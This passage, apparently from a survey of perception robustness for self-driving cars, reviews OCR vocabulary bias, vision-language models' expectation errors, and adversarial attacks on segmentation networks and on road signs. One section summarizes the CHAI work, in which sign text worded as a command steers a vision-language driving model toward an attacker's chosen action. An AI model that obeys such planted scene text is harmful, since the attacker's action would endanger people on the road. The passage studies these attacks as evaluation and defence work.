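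A segmentation-based decoder labels regions of the cropped word with characters, much as a scene segmentation network labels regions of a road scene, then reads each connected region separately. It has no direct link from one character to the next, so it has less opportunity than an attention decoder to complete a familiar word. Neighboring letters can still influence how each letter is read, because each feature in a deep convolutional network draws on a wide area of the image.

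Using the surrounding letters can also raise accuracy. When Wan and colleagues gave the CTC recognizer a module that summarizes the image at several scales, its average accuracy on the five benchmarks that supplied the vocabulary rose from 77.8% to 84.8%. But the gap on IIIT5K widened from 18.0 to 24.1 points.

The proposed remedy, mutual learning, trains an attention decoder and a segmentation decoder together. Each decoder minimizes its usual loss plus a penalty for differing from the other's output probabilities, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This raised the attention decoder's accuracy on words outside the vocabulary from 61.0% to 77.6% and cut its gap to 16.9 points, without reducing accuracy on the other benchmarks.

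A simpler method, drawing half the training images from the random strings, raised the same figure further, to 80.1%. However, it lowered average accuracy on the five benchmarks, which include many blurred or distorted images, from 85.7% to 81.8%.

### Recognizers of 2025 and 2026

Newer systems still read words outside their training vocabulary less accurately. *TiCLS* (2026) describes a text spotter (a system that finds and reads the words in a photograph) with a built-in language model. On ICDAR 2015, a benchmark of often blurred street images, the spotter correctly read 93.8% of the words in its training vocabulary but only 68.7% of the others.

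After the language model was trained on additional text, accuracy on unseen words fell to 62.9%, but this figure covers a different set of test cases. The extra text contained the words in 144 of the 368 cases previously counted as unseen, so the drop does not show that a stronger prior did harm. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 88.4% to 89.3%. In another comparison, adding the language model raised accuracy by 4.0 points on seen words and 5.2 points on unseen ones. A learned expectation can therefore help with a new word, presumably when its letter sequences are familiar.

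To test the effect of letter sequences directly, Zhang sorted the images of six standard benchmarks by the rarity of each word and of its rarest three-letter sequence. Nine English recognizers scored between 89% and 97% overall. On the 474 images that combined rare words with rare sequences, they scored 10.5 to 17.9 points lower than on the middle group. For one recognizer, PARSeq, rare sequences lowered the score by 0.1 points in common words but by 7.6 points in rare words. Zhang takes this interaction as evidence that the recognizers have trouble with new combinations of letters, in addition to a general weakness on rare words.

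| Recognizer | Rare words with rare sequences | Middle group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 74.7% | 92.6% | 17.9 |
| PARSeq | 85.2% | 99.1% | 13.9 |
| CLIP4STR, 158 million parameters | 86.9% | 98.5% | 11.6 |
| CLIP4STR, 1 billion parameters | 86.5% | 98.8% | 12.3 |
| SVTRv2 | 87.8% | 98.2% | 10.5 |

A recognizer six times as large did no better on the rare combinations. Zhang also tried 16 changes that kept the basic design, including different training losses and a separate language model to rescore the candidates. The best gained 1.3 points, which could be chance. SVTRv2, a 2025 recognizer with CTC decoding, beat PARSeq by 2.5 points, the only statistically significant improvement (p = 0.02).

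Zhang attributes that improvement to CTC, but the evidence is modest. SVTRv2 and PARSeq differ in more than their decoders. CRNN, the recognizer of Shi and colleagues, also uses CTC and has the widest gap in the table. With 17 comparisons, the probability that at least one reaches p = 0.02 by chance is about 29% if the comparisons are independent. Wan and colleagues' experiment, which changed only the decoder, is better evidence that CTC depends less on vocabulary than attention does.

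Knowledge of language cannot help a model read random text. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) compares DeepSeek-OCR, a model that turns page images into text, with 11 other systems on ordinary and random text. End-to-end models, which go from image to text in one network, had a precision of about 97% to 98% on ordinary text and lost 40 to 60 points on random text. The smallest mode of DeepSeek-OCR lost 68 points. OCR systems with separate stages for recognizing characters and applying language knowledge stayed accurate. A high score on ordinary text may therefore be a poor predictor of how well an end-to-end model reads speed limits, where language helps little.

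All these errors happen without an attacker, but an attacker can also choose the error. Song and Shmatikov showed this in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018). They made small changes to images of printed text so that Tesseract, an open-source OCR program, replaced selected words with their antonyms, while a human reader would still see the original text. The work concerned document images, and it showed early on that text recognizers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, as image classifiers are.

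### Familiar things with one detail changed

Vision-language models learn from large collections of text and images, so they have expectations about objects as well as words. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang et al., 2025) tested five of them: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers first showed the models unaltered subjects, and all five identified them and gave the correct counts every time. They then altered one detail, such as adding a leg to an animal, and asked neutrally worded questions like "How many legs does this animal have?"

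| Subject | Typical alteration | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Changed number of stripes, points or circles | 6.1% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
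| Optical illusions | Original illusions, and versions with the answer reversed | 50.9% |

The average accuracy over the seven subjects was 17.05%, and 75.7% of all answers matched the one the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern. The illusions raised the average because they were yes-or-no questions, on which guessing gives 50%. Without them, it would be 11.4%.

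The grids show that a model's expectations can come from the rest of the image as well as from training. The models could not have memorized the patterns, because the researchers had invented them. Yet 43% of the answers about the odd cell gave the number that would have fitted its neighbors.

The models' vision encoders had captured much of the missing detail. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoders' output, and it counted the animals' legs correctly 95% of the time. Removing the background more than doubled the models' average accuracy, to 38.1%. Asking them to check their answers or rely only on the image barely helped. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models reasoned longer, then declined with further reasoning.

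Some of the tasks were hard for people too. Human participants scored between about 45% and 96% under a time limit, so some of the models' errors may not be due to bias.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this objection by keeping most counts small and checking every image by hand. Its dataset has 554 pairs of images, each with a normal version and one with an unusual count, such as a car with six wheels. Twenty-five people viewed each image for a few seconds, and their majority answer was right for 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen vision-language models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. In about 77% of their errors on the altered images, the models gave the usual count.

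The models tested in *CounterCount* included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026. Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones, below the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%). These scores don't show that models have improved since the tests by Vo and colleagues, because the images and question formats differ. The main results come from four-option multiple-choice questions, though open-ended questions gave a similar average of 46.8%.

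Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with the models' reasoning mode off. Turning it on for four open-weight models raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points on average. They did not repeat this with the two closed models, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems.

The models also gave the usual count more often when something was missing, such as one leg of four (64% to 67% of cases), than when something had been added (22% to 36%). If the same held for text, a model would be more likely to overlook a missing stroke or word than an extra one. This remains a guess for road signs, because the images in *CounterCount* show animals, objects and symbols.

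Both studies suggest that recognizing the subject triggers the usual answer. In *CounterCount*, replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word such as "animal" made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images had unusual counts. The model tended to give the usual count incorrectly when it attended less to the parts in question.

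Prompting a model to look at a specific part of the image may work better than telling it to be careful. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that prompts about specific areas of the image can remove the bias in two open models, Qwen 2.5 VL and Kimi-VL. A sign reader could do something similar by cropping the image to the number. But if the crop still shows the sign's shape and color, the model can still recognize the type of sign and be biased toward its usual content.

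### Meaningless and damaged text

Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, studied the same effect with text. They changed "PULL" on a photographed sign to "PULLa" and "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL", and the models still answered with the original words. The researchers then built TextHalu-Bench, a set of 1,730 samples that focuses on text with little or no meaning, including isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. It is more relevant to driving than the other benchmarks in this section because one of its sources is RoadText, a collection of text from driving videos, and transportation is one of its five categories.

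People reached an F1 score of 96.8 on this test, which combines the share of answers that are correct with the share of the text found. GPT-4o scored 45.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.2. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, scored slightly higher, at 48.3. These models are from 2024 and early 2025. The scores combine all five categories, so they don't show the error rate for road text alone.

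The benchmark also includes partly hidden and low-contrast text, so its overall score combines errors of expectation with errors caused by characters that are hard to see. The edited words are clearer evidence of expectation errors because the model read the same sign correctly without the extra letter.

Liu and colleagues found that the layers of a model that paid more attention to the text in an image were less likely to favor the wrong word. Their remedy locates the text, selects the layer that attends to it most and mixes a tenth of that layer's output into the final layer's. This requires no training. It raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL to 53.8 and that of another model, Mini-Monkey, from 46.5 to 50.6. Prompting Mini-Monkey to examine the text regions before answering gained only 0.3 points. The best result was still 43 points below human performance.

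A text reader should sometimes give no answer when text is damaged. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 400 images of documents, such as identity cards and receipts, in which the researchers had blurred or covered some characters. A model had to report every character that a person could still identify, including damaged ones, and leave a space for any that nobody could read. On a speed sign, this would mean reporting "?0" when dirt covers the first digit.

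| Model | Clear characters | Damaged characters | Average, including the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B with special training | 55.5 | 61.3 | 58.1 |

These scores measure how similar each answer is to the correct text, not how often a model invents text. To calculate a score, the number of edits needed to correct the answer is divided by the length of the longer string, and the result is subtracted from one. Reading "30" as "80" therefore scores 0.5, although in a car it would be entirely wrong. GPT-4o and Claude scored lower on clear characters than on damaged ones, which suggests that damage wasn't the main problem. Some of the low scores may come from the unusual task of sorting characters by legibility, which only the last model was trained to do.

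He and colleagues first trained that model on worked examples of reasoning about damaged text, which raised its average to 52.2. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for keeping legible characters and leaving out illegible ones, which raised the average to 58.1. Its scores on standard OCR tasks barely changed, so at least on these documents, the model learned to leave out illegible characters without getting worse at reading clear text.

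### From test images to a road sign

These tests use images chosen to violate expectations, whereas most road signs fit them, so the scores aren't error rates for driving. An accuracy of 49.5% on altered images doesn't mean that a car with such a model would misread half the signs it passed.

The test material also differs from speed signs, since the counting tests involve objects rather than characters. TextHalu-Bench contains isolated numbers, but its combined score doesn't show how often a model misreads one number as another plausible one, such as 35 as 85.

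A driving system has to read a sign while approaching it, but most of these tests use a single still image. More pixels should help a recognizer that can't make out the characters, though they may help less if a vision-language model has recognized the sign type and falls back on the usual content for that type. Vo and colleagues tested their images at three sizes, from 384 to 1,152 pixels along the longer side, and size had little effect on accuracy. However, they only rescaled the same pictures, while a camera that moves closer to a sign records new detail.

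Laboratory tests also differ from driving in how much time a model has to answer. Reasoning improved the counts somewhat, but Alzahrani and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) for each answer. At an illustrative speed of 50 tokens a second, even 1,000 tokens would take 20 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 280 meters. Reasoning that helps in a laboratory may therefore finish after the car has passed the sign.

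### Text that a model follows as an instruction

A vision-language model can also read text correctly but misuse it. The counting tests showed a mild form of this. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to an altered image, such as "Adidas" to a logo with four stripes, counting accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. The name was accurate but irrelevant to the count, and it made the usual answer more likely.

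Text in the scene can have a stronger effect when it is worded as a command. *CHAI* (Burbano and colleagues, 2025) studied signs whose text steers a vision-language model toward an action chosen by an attacker. The attack succeeded in up to 81.8% of cases in tests with a driving model, and in more than 87% when printed signs were tested with a small robotic vehicle. Unlike an optimized printed patch, which needs no readable message, these signs work only if the model interprets the words.

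Better character recognition doesn't protect against such signs and could make the attack more reliable. The results come from research systems, and a small vehicle in a controlled setting differs greatly from a production car in traffic. A driving model can't ignore all written commands, because legitimate construction signs may require drivers to stop, merge or take a detour. It needs to read the words correctly and also determine whether they belong to an official sign that applies to its lane.

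## Digital tests of segmentation: noise, weather and misleading context

Like text recognizers, the segmentation network that labels the rest of the scene can fail when the picture changes, and researchers mostly test this digitally. They alter an image file after the camera has recorded it, run the network again and compare the new mIoU with the original score. The alteration may be noise computed to cause errors, simulated blur or bad weather, or an edit that removes an object from the scene.

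### Attacking every pixel at once

To fool a classifier, an attacker has to change one answer. A segmentation network gives about two million answers for a Cityscapes image, one per pixel, and the attacker tries to make as many of them wrong as possible. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, start from the usual objective, which is to find a perturbation δ that makes the average loss as large as possible:

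maximize (1/N) Σ L(i, x + δ), with |δ(j)| ≤ ε for every color value j

Here x is the original image, N the number of pixels, and L(i, x + δ) the cross-entropy loss of pixel i in the altered image. The limit ε is often 8/255. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value can change by at most 8. Gu and colleagues describe such changes as imperceptible to people.

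The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats a small step many times:

x(t+1) = clip[x(t) + α sign(∇L)]

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which each color value must move to raise the loss, and α is the step size. The clip function moves any value past the limit back to the limit.

Averaging the loss over pixels makes this method inefficient. Once a pixel has the wrong label, further lowering p, the probability of the right class, does not reduce the mIoU. But the pixel's loss, −log p, keeps growing, and so does its influence on the next step, because the gradient with respect to the score of the right class has size 1 − p. For a wrong pixel with p = 0.001, that size is 0.999, about ten times the 0.1 for a correct pixel with p = 0.9.

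SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues propose, weights the two groups differently:

L = (1 − λ)/N × Σ L(i) over correct pixels + λ/N × Σ L(i) over wrong pixels

The weight λ increases during the attack as λ(t) = (t − 1)/(2T), where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the first step λ is zero, so only correctly labelled pixels count. At step 11 of 20 it is 0.25, which gives a correctly labelled pixel three times the weight of a wrongly labelled one, and by the end the two count almost equally. Keeping λ at zero throughout works less well because wrongly labelled pixels then have no weight and can return to their correct labels.

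### Later ways to weight the pixels

*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) replaces the loss. One version uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two distributions, whose gradient vanishes as p approaches zero. Another masks misclassified pixels out of the cross-entropy, at the risk that some of them flip back and forth between correct and incorrect.

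A further version aims at mIoU directly. Because mIoU adds up pixels over the whole test set, an attacker can't minimize it one image at a time, but the score has an upper bound that separates by image:

IoU = TP/(TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP/(TP + FN)

The right-hand side is the share of a class's pixels that the network labels correctly. Croce and colleagues divide each pixel's masked loss by the number of pixels that its class has in the training images, to lower the average of this share over classes. This gives small objects more weight per pixel. With the class shares of the InfraParis dataset, a sign pixel would get 54 times the weight of a road pixel.

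Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, use a loss with an adjustable parameter q:

L(q) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^(1−q). With q = 0, the wrong pixel from the example above has an influence of about 0.001 and the correct one 0.09, so the correct pixel now has about 90 times as much influence. The researchers estimate that the influence peaks at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q). Their attack raises q from −2 to 1, which moves the peak from p = 0.75 to near zero and makes the loss ordinary cross-entropy by the last step.

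### Why early claims of robustness were too high

The first large study of the subject, *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* by Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2018), came before these improvements. According to Gu and colleagues, it found that standard networks had some inherent robustness and that adversarial images often stopped working when rescaled. Matyasko and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to attacks that averaged the cross-entropy over all pixels and converged slowly.

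The number of attack steps alone can change whether a network appears robust. Gu and colleagues attacked PSPNet, a convolutional network, on Cityscapes with plain PGD and a limit of 8/255. The table gives its mIoU after standard training and after two kinds of adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data.

| Training | No attack | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
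|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.98% | 0.96% | 0.61% | 0.42% | 0.27% |
| Adversarial, with 3-step PGD | 71.28% | 28.79% | 17.3% | 9.29% | 3.95% |
| Adversarial, DDCAT method | 71.86% | 24.40% | 20.90% | 17.93% | 12.97% |

The network in the second row seems to have kept a good part of its ability after ten steps, but it has almost none left after a hundred. The standard network's score also puts an upper limit on its IoU for traffic signs. Its 19 class scores average 0.27%, so they add up to about 5.1%, and the IoU for signs would reach that only if every other class scored zero.

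An attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness, since a stronger attack may cause more errors. Croce and colleagues therefore combine their three attacks in an ensemble called SEA, which runs 300 steps of each and keeps the most damaging results. Each run starts with twice the permitted perturbation and shrinks it to the limit, which helps when the search gets stuck. They attacked a DDCAT network on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, with a perturbation limit of only 2/255. SegPGD reduced its mIoU to 2.2%, and SEA reduced it to 0.1%.

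SEA has an advantage in this comparison because it runs three attacks where the others run one, but the extra computing time doesn't explain the whole difference. With equal numbers of steps, the best of the three new attacks still gave a lower mIoU than both SegPGD and CosPGD, another reweighted attack, in 17 of 18 cases. An acknowledged limitation of SEA is that all three attacks rely on gradients, so it could overestimate the robustness of a network whose design hides useful gradients.

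### Attacks and benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Matyasko and colleagues gave all attacks the same 300 steps and the same rule for choosing the step size, so only the loss differed. The table shows PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes.

| Attack | Standard, ε = 0.25/255 | Standard, ε = 1/255 | DDCAT, ε = 0.25/255 | DDCAT, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 12.9% | 1.0% | 34.9% | 6.4% |
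| SegPGD | 9.2% | 0.3% | 34.1% | 5.8% |
| CosPGD | 5.8% | 0.1% | 32.1% | 1.5% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 6.5% | 0.1% | 32.4% | 1.8% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 5.0% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 1.6% |
| Adjustable q | 5.6% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 2.1% |

The new attack had the best average rank over all 21 settings in the paper, which also cover Pascal VOC and ADE20K, a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes. On these Cityscapes networks, it was no better than the masked loss. The differences between the newer attacks are small compared with the damage they all do. A change of one brightness step cut the DDCAT network's score from 64.7% to about 2%, whereas Gu and colleagues had measured 12.97% for a DDCAT network when the attack was allowed changes eight times as large. The comparison is rough because the unattacked scores differ between the two tests, but the earlier figure was clearly too favorable.

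The smallest perturbation in the table is a quarter step, which rounding would erase in an ordinary image file because files with 8 bits per color value store only whole steps. The attack exists only in the more precise numbers that the network receives as input, so it measures how sensitive the network's calculations are, not what a camera could record.

The networks in that table use an old design, but newer ones are also vulnerable. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 trained segmentation networks with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. With 20 steps and a limit of 8/255 on the change in each value, nearly all of them failed completely, and their scores on Cityscapes were close to zero. They did somewhat better when the limit applied to the total size of the perturbation. Under that limit, networks with higher ordinary scores were also more robust. Network size alone was a poor guide to robustness,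 as Mask2Former was more robust than the much larger InternImage.

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) reports that its attack reduced mIoU to below 3% on Pascal VOC after ten steps. *SegPAR* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the network's output labels, not its weights. It changes a small share of the pixels and reduced PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes to 5.7%. The attack works by trial and error on one fixed image, and took an average of about 680 tries against DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC. A moving car never gives an attacker the same image twice, and even at one try per frame, 680 tries would take 40 seconds at 17 frames a second.

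Models that segment whatever a user names or points to are also vulnerable. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026), a perturbation reduced mIoU from 78.42% to 3.96% on one image dataset, and the same perturbation worked for different requests. It degraded segmentation from text requests more than from points or boxes. The images were not road scenes, but some newer driving systems use this kind of segmentation.

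### Blur, noise and bad weather

Ordinary image degradation needs no attacker, so it affects many more trips than computed noise does. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, made the first exhaustive study of how it affects segmentation. They generated almost 400,000 degraded images from Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and ADE20K and tested variants of one network, DeepLabv3+. Variants that scored better on clean images were usually also more robust. Some design choices separately had a large effect on robustness, including the use of a component that its developers had optimized only for clean images.

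*SemSegBench & DetecBench* extends this to many designs with 15 simulated corruptions: three types of noise, four types of blur, snow, frost, fog, and changes in brightness, contrast, shape, resolution and compression. Its main measure is a network's lowest mIoU under any of these corruptions at medium strength. An average can hide a serious weakness. A network that scored 60% under 14 corruptions and 5% under the last would average 56%, although it would be useless in that last condition.

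By this measure, networks with transformer encoders were clearly more robust than convolutional ones. InternImage did best, but it still scored far lower than on clean images. DeepLabV3 did poorly despite reasonable scores on clean images. Over the years, scores on clean images have risen faster than scores on degraded ones.

The list does not include dirt on the lens, though frost and frosted-glass blur are similar. Unlike most of the other corruptions, dirt covers the same part of every frame. A system that tracks a sign over several frames would see different sensor noise in each one, but dirt covering the sign would keep hiding it until the sign moved to a clear part of the image.

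Simulated weather is a useful test only if networks react to it as they do to real weather. To check this, the benchmark's researchers took networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on ACDC (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a dataset of similar street scenes photographed in fog, rain and snow and at night. A network's average score over all 15 corruptions correlated very strongly with its score on ACDC. Scores on simulated snow alone also correlated strongly with ACDC scores, but scores on simulated fog and brightness correlated only weakly.

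Developers can use simulated corruptions to choose between two networks, but they need real images to learn how well the chosen one works at night in the rain. The researchers' conclusion that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy, and that nobody needs to photograph the real conditions, therefore goes too far for cars. A correlation shows that networks rank in a similar order on both tests, not that they reach similar scores. If every network lost a tenth of its score in simulated fog and half in real fog, the correlation would be perfect, yet the simulation would badly understate the danger.

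The result for fog may be weak because the simulated fog is a two-dimensional effect that ignores distance. Real fog hides distant objects first, including signs the car has yet to reach. The same project tested 61 object detectors, the type of network that usually finds signs, with corruptions that account for depth. The detectors failed almost completely under this fog and two kinds of motion blur. These were general detectors tested on everyday photographs, so the result doesn't give an error rate for signs.

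A network's mIoU in bad weather is also a poor guide to its score for the traffic-sign class. When an attack drives the average close to zero, every class must be close to zero too, but an average of 60% over 19 classes is compatible with almost any score for signs, even zero. The loss of fine detail lowers the score for signs more than for large objects.

### Labels inferred from the surroundings

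A sign reader expects certain content because of the type of sign. A segmentation network has a similar expectation, which comes from the rest of the scene. Gray pavement may be road or sidewalk, and a small piece of it often looks the same in either case. The surroundings then decide, and Bayes' rule applies as it did for signs:

p(class | piece, surroundings) ∝ p(piece | class) × p(class | surroundings)

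Suppose the gray texture favors road over sidewalk by 2 to 1. If a row of parked cars next to it makes sidewalk ten times as likely as road, the posterior odds are 10/2, or 5 to 1, for sidewalk. Without the cars, and with equal prior odds, the label would be road. These numbers are illustrative, and a network doesn't compute the two factors separately. It learns the prior from the training images because using the surroundings usually lowers the loss.

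Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2019) measured this dependence in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*. They removed selected objects from photographs, filled the gaps with plausible background and compared the networks' output before and after. The labels of the remaining objects should not have changed. The title refers to their finding that the networks relied heavily on the presence of cars to segment sidewalks. Adding edited images to the training data made the networks less dependent on context without harming their ordinary performance.

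The filled-in area may contain traces that people overlook but that affect the network's output, so some of the changed labels could come from those traces and not from the missing object. The method still tests something that noise and weather do not, because the altered pictures are plausible street scenes and a change such as an empty curb is not a defect in the image.

Context probably matters for signs too, although the sidewalk result doesn't show how much. In training images, a sign usually stands on a pole at the side of the road. A temporary sign on the ground or on a truck lacks these surroundings, and a network that relied on them might label the sign on the truck as part of the truck. It might also mistake a round advertisement on a pole for a sign.

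### How far a local change can reach

The receptive field of a pixel's label is the part of the image that can influence it. In a convolutional network it grows from layer to layer:

new width = old width + (k − 1) × s

Here k is the filter's width and s is the distance, in original pixels, between neighboring cells of the grid the filter reads. With filters three cells wide and no change in resolution, the field is 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide after one, two and three layers. If each layer also halves the resolution, the widths are 3, 7 and 15 pixels, reaching 63 after five layers.

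Changes to pixels near the center of the field tend to affect the output most. Along one dimension, three such layers without a change of resolution give 27 paths from the image to the output, of which seven start at the central pixel and only one starts at each edge pixel.

Designers enlarge the receptive field because a wide view helps a network tell a road from a sidewalk. PSPNet averages features over large regions, including the whole image, and adds the result to every cell. In a transformer, every piece of the image can influence every other piece. These connections also let a change in one place alter labels elsewhere. Nakka and Salzmann (*Indirect Local Attacks for Context-Aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, 2020) confined perturbations to a small region and changed the labels of objects outside it. The more accurate networks were more sensitive to these attacks because they used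 more context.

Shekhar and colleagues made newer measurements on Cityscapes. They placed a 200-by-200-pixel square with an optimized pattern, covering under 2% of the picture, at the center of each validation image. Their baseline was a square of random noise that hides the same part of the scene, so the difference between the two columns is due to the optimized pattern.

| Network | mIoU with random patch | mIoU with patch optimized for this network |
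|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 90.0% | 79.1% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2% | 73.2% |
| PIDNet-S | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| ICNet | 65.6% | 62.0% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.4% | 29.9% |
| SegFormer | 81.2% | 44.9% |

The paper concludes that the effects stay local in convolutional networks but not in transformers. SegFormer, a transformer, lost 36 points, which fits the explanation based on receptive field. But BiSeNetV2 is convolutional and lost even more, so the type of network doesn't explain everything. Local effects can also be harmful. In one example, a patch made PIDNet-L label parts of the road ahead as fence or sidewalk, including pixels that the patch didn't cover.

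The score for vegetation fell very little while the researchers optimized the patches for the three PIDNets. The score for sky hardly changed, except that PIDNet-L began to lose accuracy on it in the later rounds. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that sky is a simple class. Its position may also have protected it, because the center of a driving image usually shows the road ahead, with the sky some distance above.

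A patch made for one network had almost no effect on another, even between PIDNets that differ mainly in size. The largest loss on a different network was 0.23 percentage points. An attacker who doesn't know which network a car uses would gain little from these patches. Early studies found that noise over the whole image also transferred poorly between networks, but Gu and colleagues point to their own later work, in which they made adversarial images that transferred between segmentation networks.

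### From an image file to a car

To add computed noise, an attacker must be able to change the image between the camera and the network. Someone with that much access to a car's computer could interfere with it in simpler ways. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* that an attacker without that access can alter objects but not the background, such as the sky. Printers also reproduce the noise's colors imperfectly.

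According to the survey, researchers designing a printed pattern commonly simulate changes in view and lighting, including rotations of up to 15 degrees and brightness changes of up to 0.25. If brightness is measured from 0 to 1, that change is about eight times the limit of 8/255 in the noise tests, so a patch has to be far more conspicuous than the noise.

The tests also evaluate only the label map. They treat each image separately and leave out the tracking, maps and other sensors that a car may use. An mIoU near zero doesn't show whether the car would brake, swerve or continue. mIoU counts every pixel of a class equally, so missing a sign at the next junction lowers the score as much as missing an equally large one on a side street that the car will never enter.

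Digital tests let researchers repeat an experiment exactly and change one thing at a time, which is hardly possible in traffic. They can also disprove a claim of safety, since a network that fails when color values change by 1/255 has no general protection against small changes, whatever its score on clean images. The weather results apply to cars more directly, because fog and darkness occur without an attacker and ACDC consists of real photographs. It is uncertain whether a patch that works in an image file also works on the street, and only a printed pattern in front of a real camera can test this.

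## Physical trials with altered signs on research models

In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether altered road signs could endanger cars. One group had printed altered stop signs that a classifier labeled as speed limit signs. Another had filmed printed altered signs while driving toward them, and its detector still recognized nearly all of them. Later trials resolved much of the dispute, but they mostly used models that the researchers could run and inspect themselves.

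### What a pattern loses on the way to the camera

A camera captures less fine detail as a sign gets farther away. With the earlier example camera, whose focal length is 2,200 pixels, a mark one centimeter wide covers 2.2 pixels at 10 meters, 0.9 at 25 meters and 0.4 at 50. Once a mark is smaller than a pixel, the sensor averages it with its surroundings, so a fine pattern of light and dark dots turns into an even gray. A flat sign seen from 60 degrees to the side appears half as wide, and glare can cover part of it. Besides the color errors of printing, Wang and colleagues note in their survey that cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighboring pixels accurately.

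In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of distance. They cropped 100 photographs of stop signs and altered them with three methods to fool the YOLO detector. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 meters, which they considered equivalent to a few meters for a full-size sign.

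| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Iterated attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 meters, the iterated attack cut YOLO's detection rate by more than half, but at 1.5 meters YOLO detected the altered prints about as often as the clean ones. A one-step pattern computed on a classifier was still effective at 1.5 meters, probably because its coarser shapes stayed visible. It lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 meters and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 meters.

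The researchers also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove toward it. In one run, YOLO classified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognized it correctly in all the others. They concluded that a car taking a majority vote over many frames would rarely misread an altered sign.

None of the three methods accounted for changes in distance or angle when computing the pattern. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their attack on the detector was inefficient because it also targeted irrelevant outputs, such as box coordinates. Their results show that a pattern made for one view tends to fail in others. The researchers left open whether someone could make one pattern that works across many views.

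### Optimizing over many views

The usual answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), a method introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Instead of lowering the loss for one image, the attacker lowers the average loss over a range of simulated views:

minimize E[J(f(t(x + δ)), y*)], with t drawn at random from T

Here x is the image of the object, δ the change to it, f the network and y* the answer that the attacker wants. The loss J is small when the network gives y* a high probability. Each t is one transformation, such as a rotation, a change of size or a change of brightness, and T is the range from which the computer draws them. Since nobody can compute the average over every possible view, the program estimates it from N samples:

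(1/N) Σ J(f(t(i)(x + δ)), y*)

It then changes δ in the direction that lowers this average.

As an illustration, suppose pattern A gives the desired answer a probability of 0.99 at one of five distances and 0.05 at the other four, while pattern B gives it 0.6 at all five. With the loss −log p, the average loss is 2.40 for A and 0.51 for B. The optimizer minimizes this average, so it selects B, although A works better at one distance.

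"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" used EOT to make 3D-printed objects that fooled classifiers from a wide range of viewpoints. However, a pattern with a low average can still fail in some views, and the method prepares it only for conditions that T includes. If T leaves out headlight glare, for instance, the calculation does nothing to make the pattern robust to it.

### The objective of RP2

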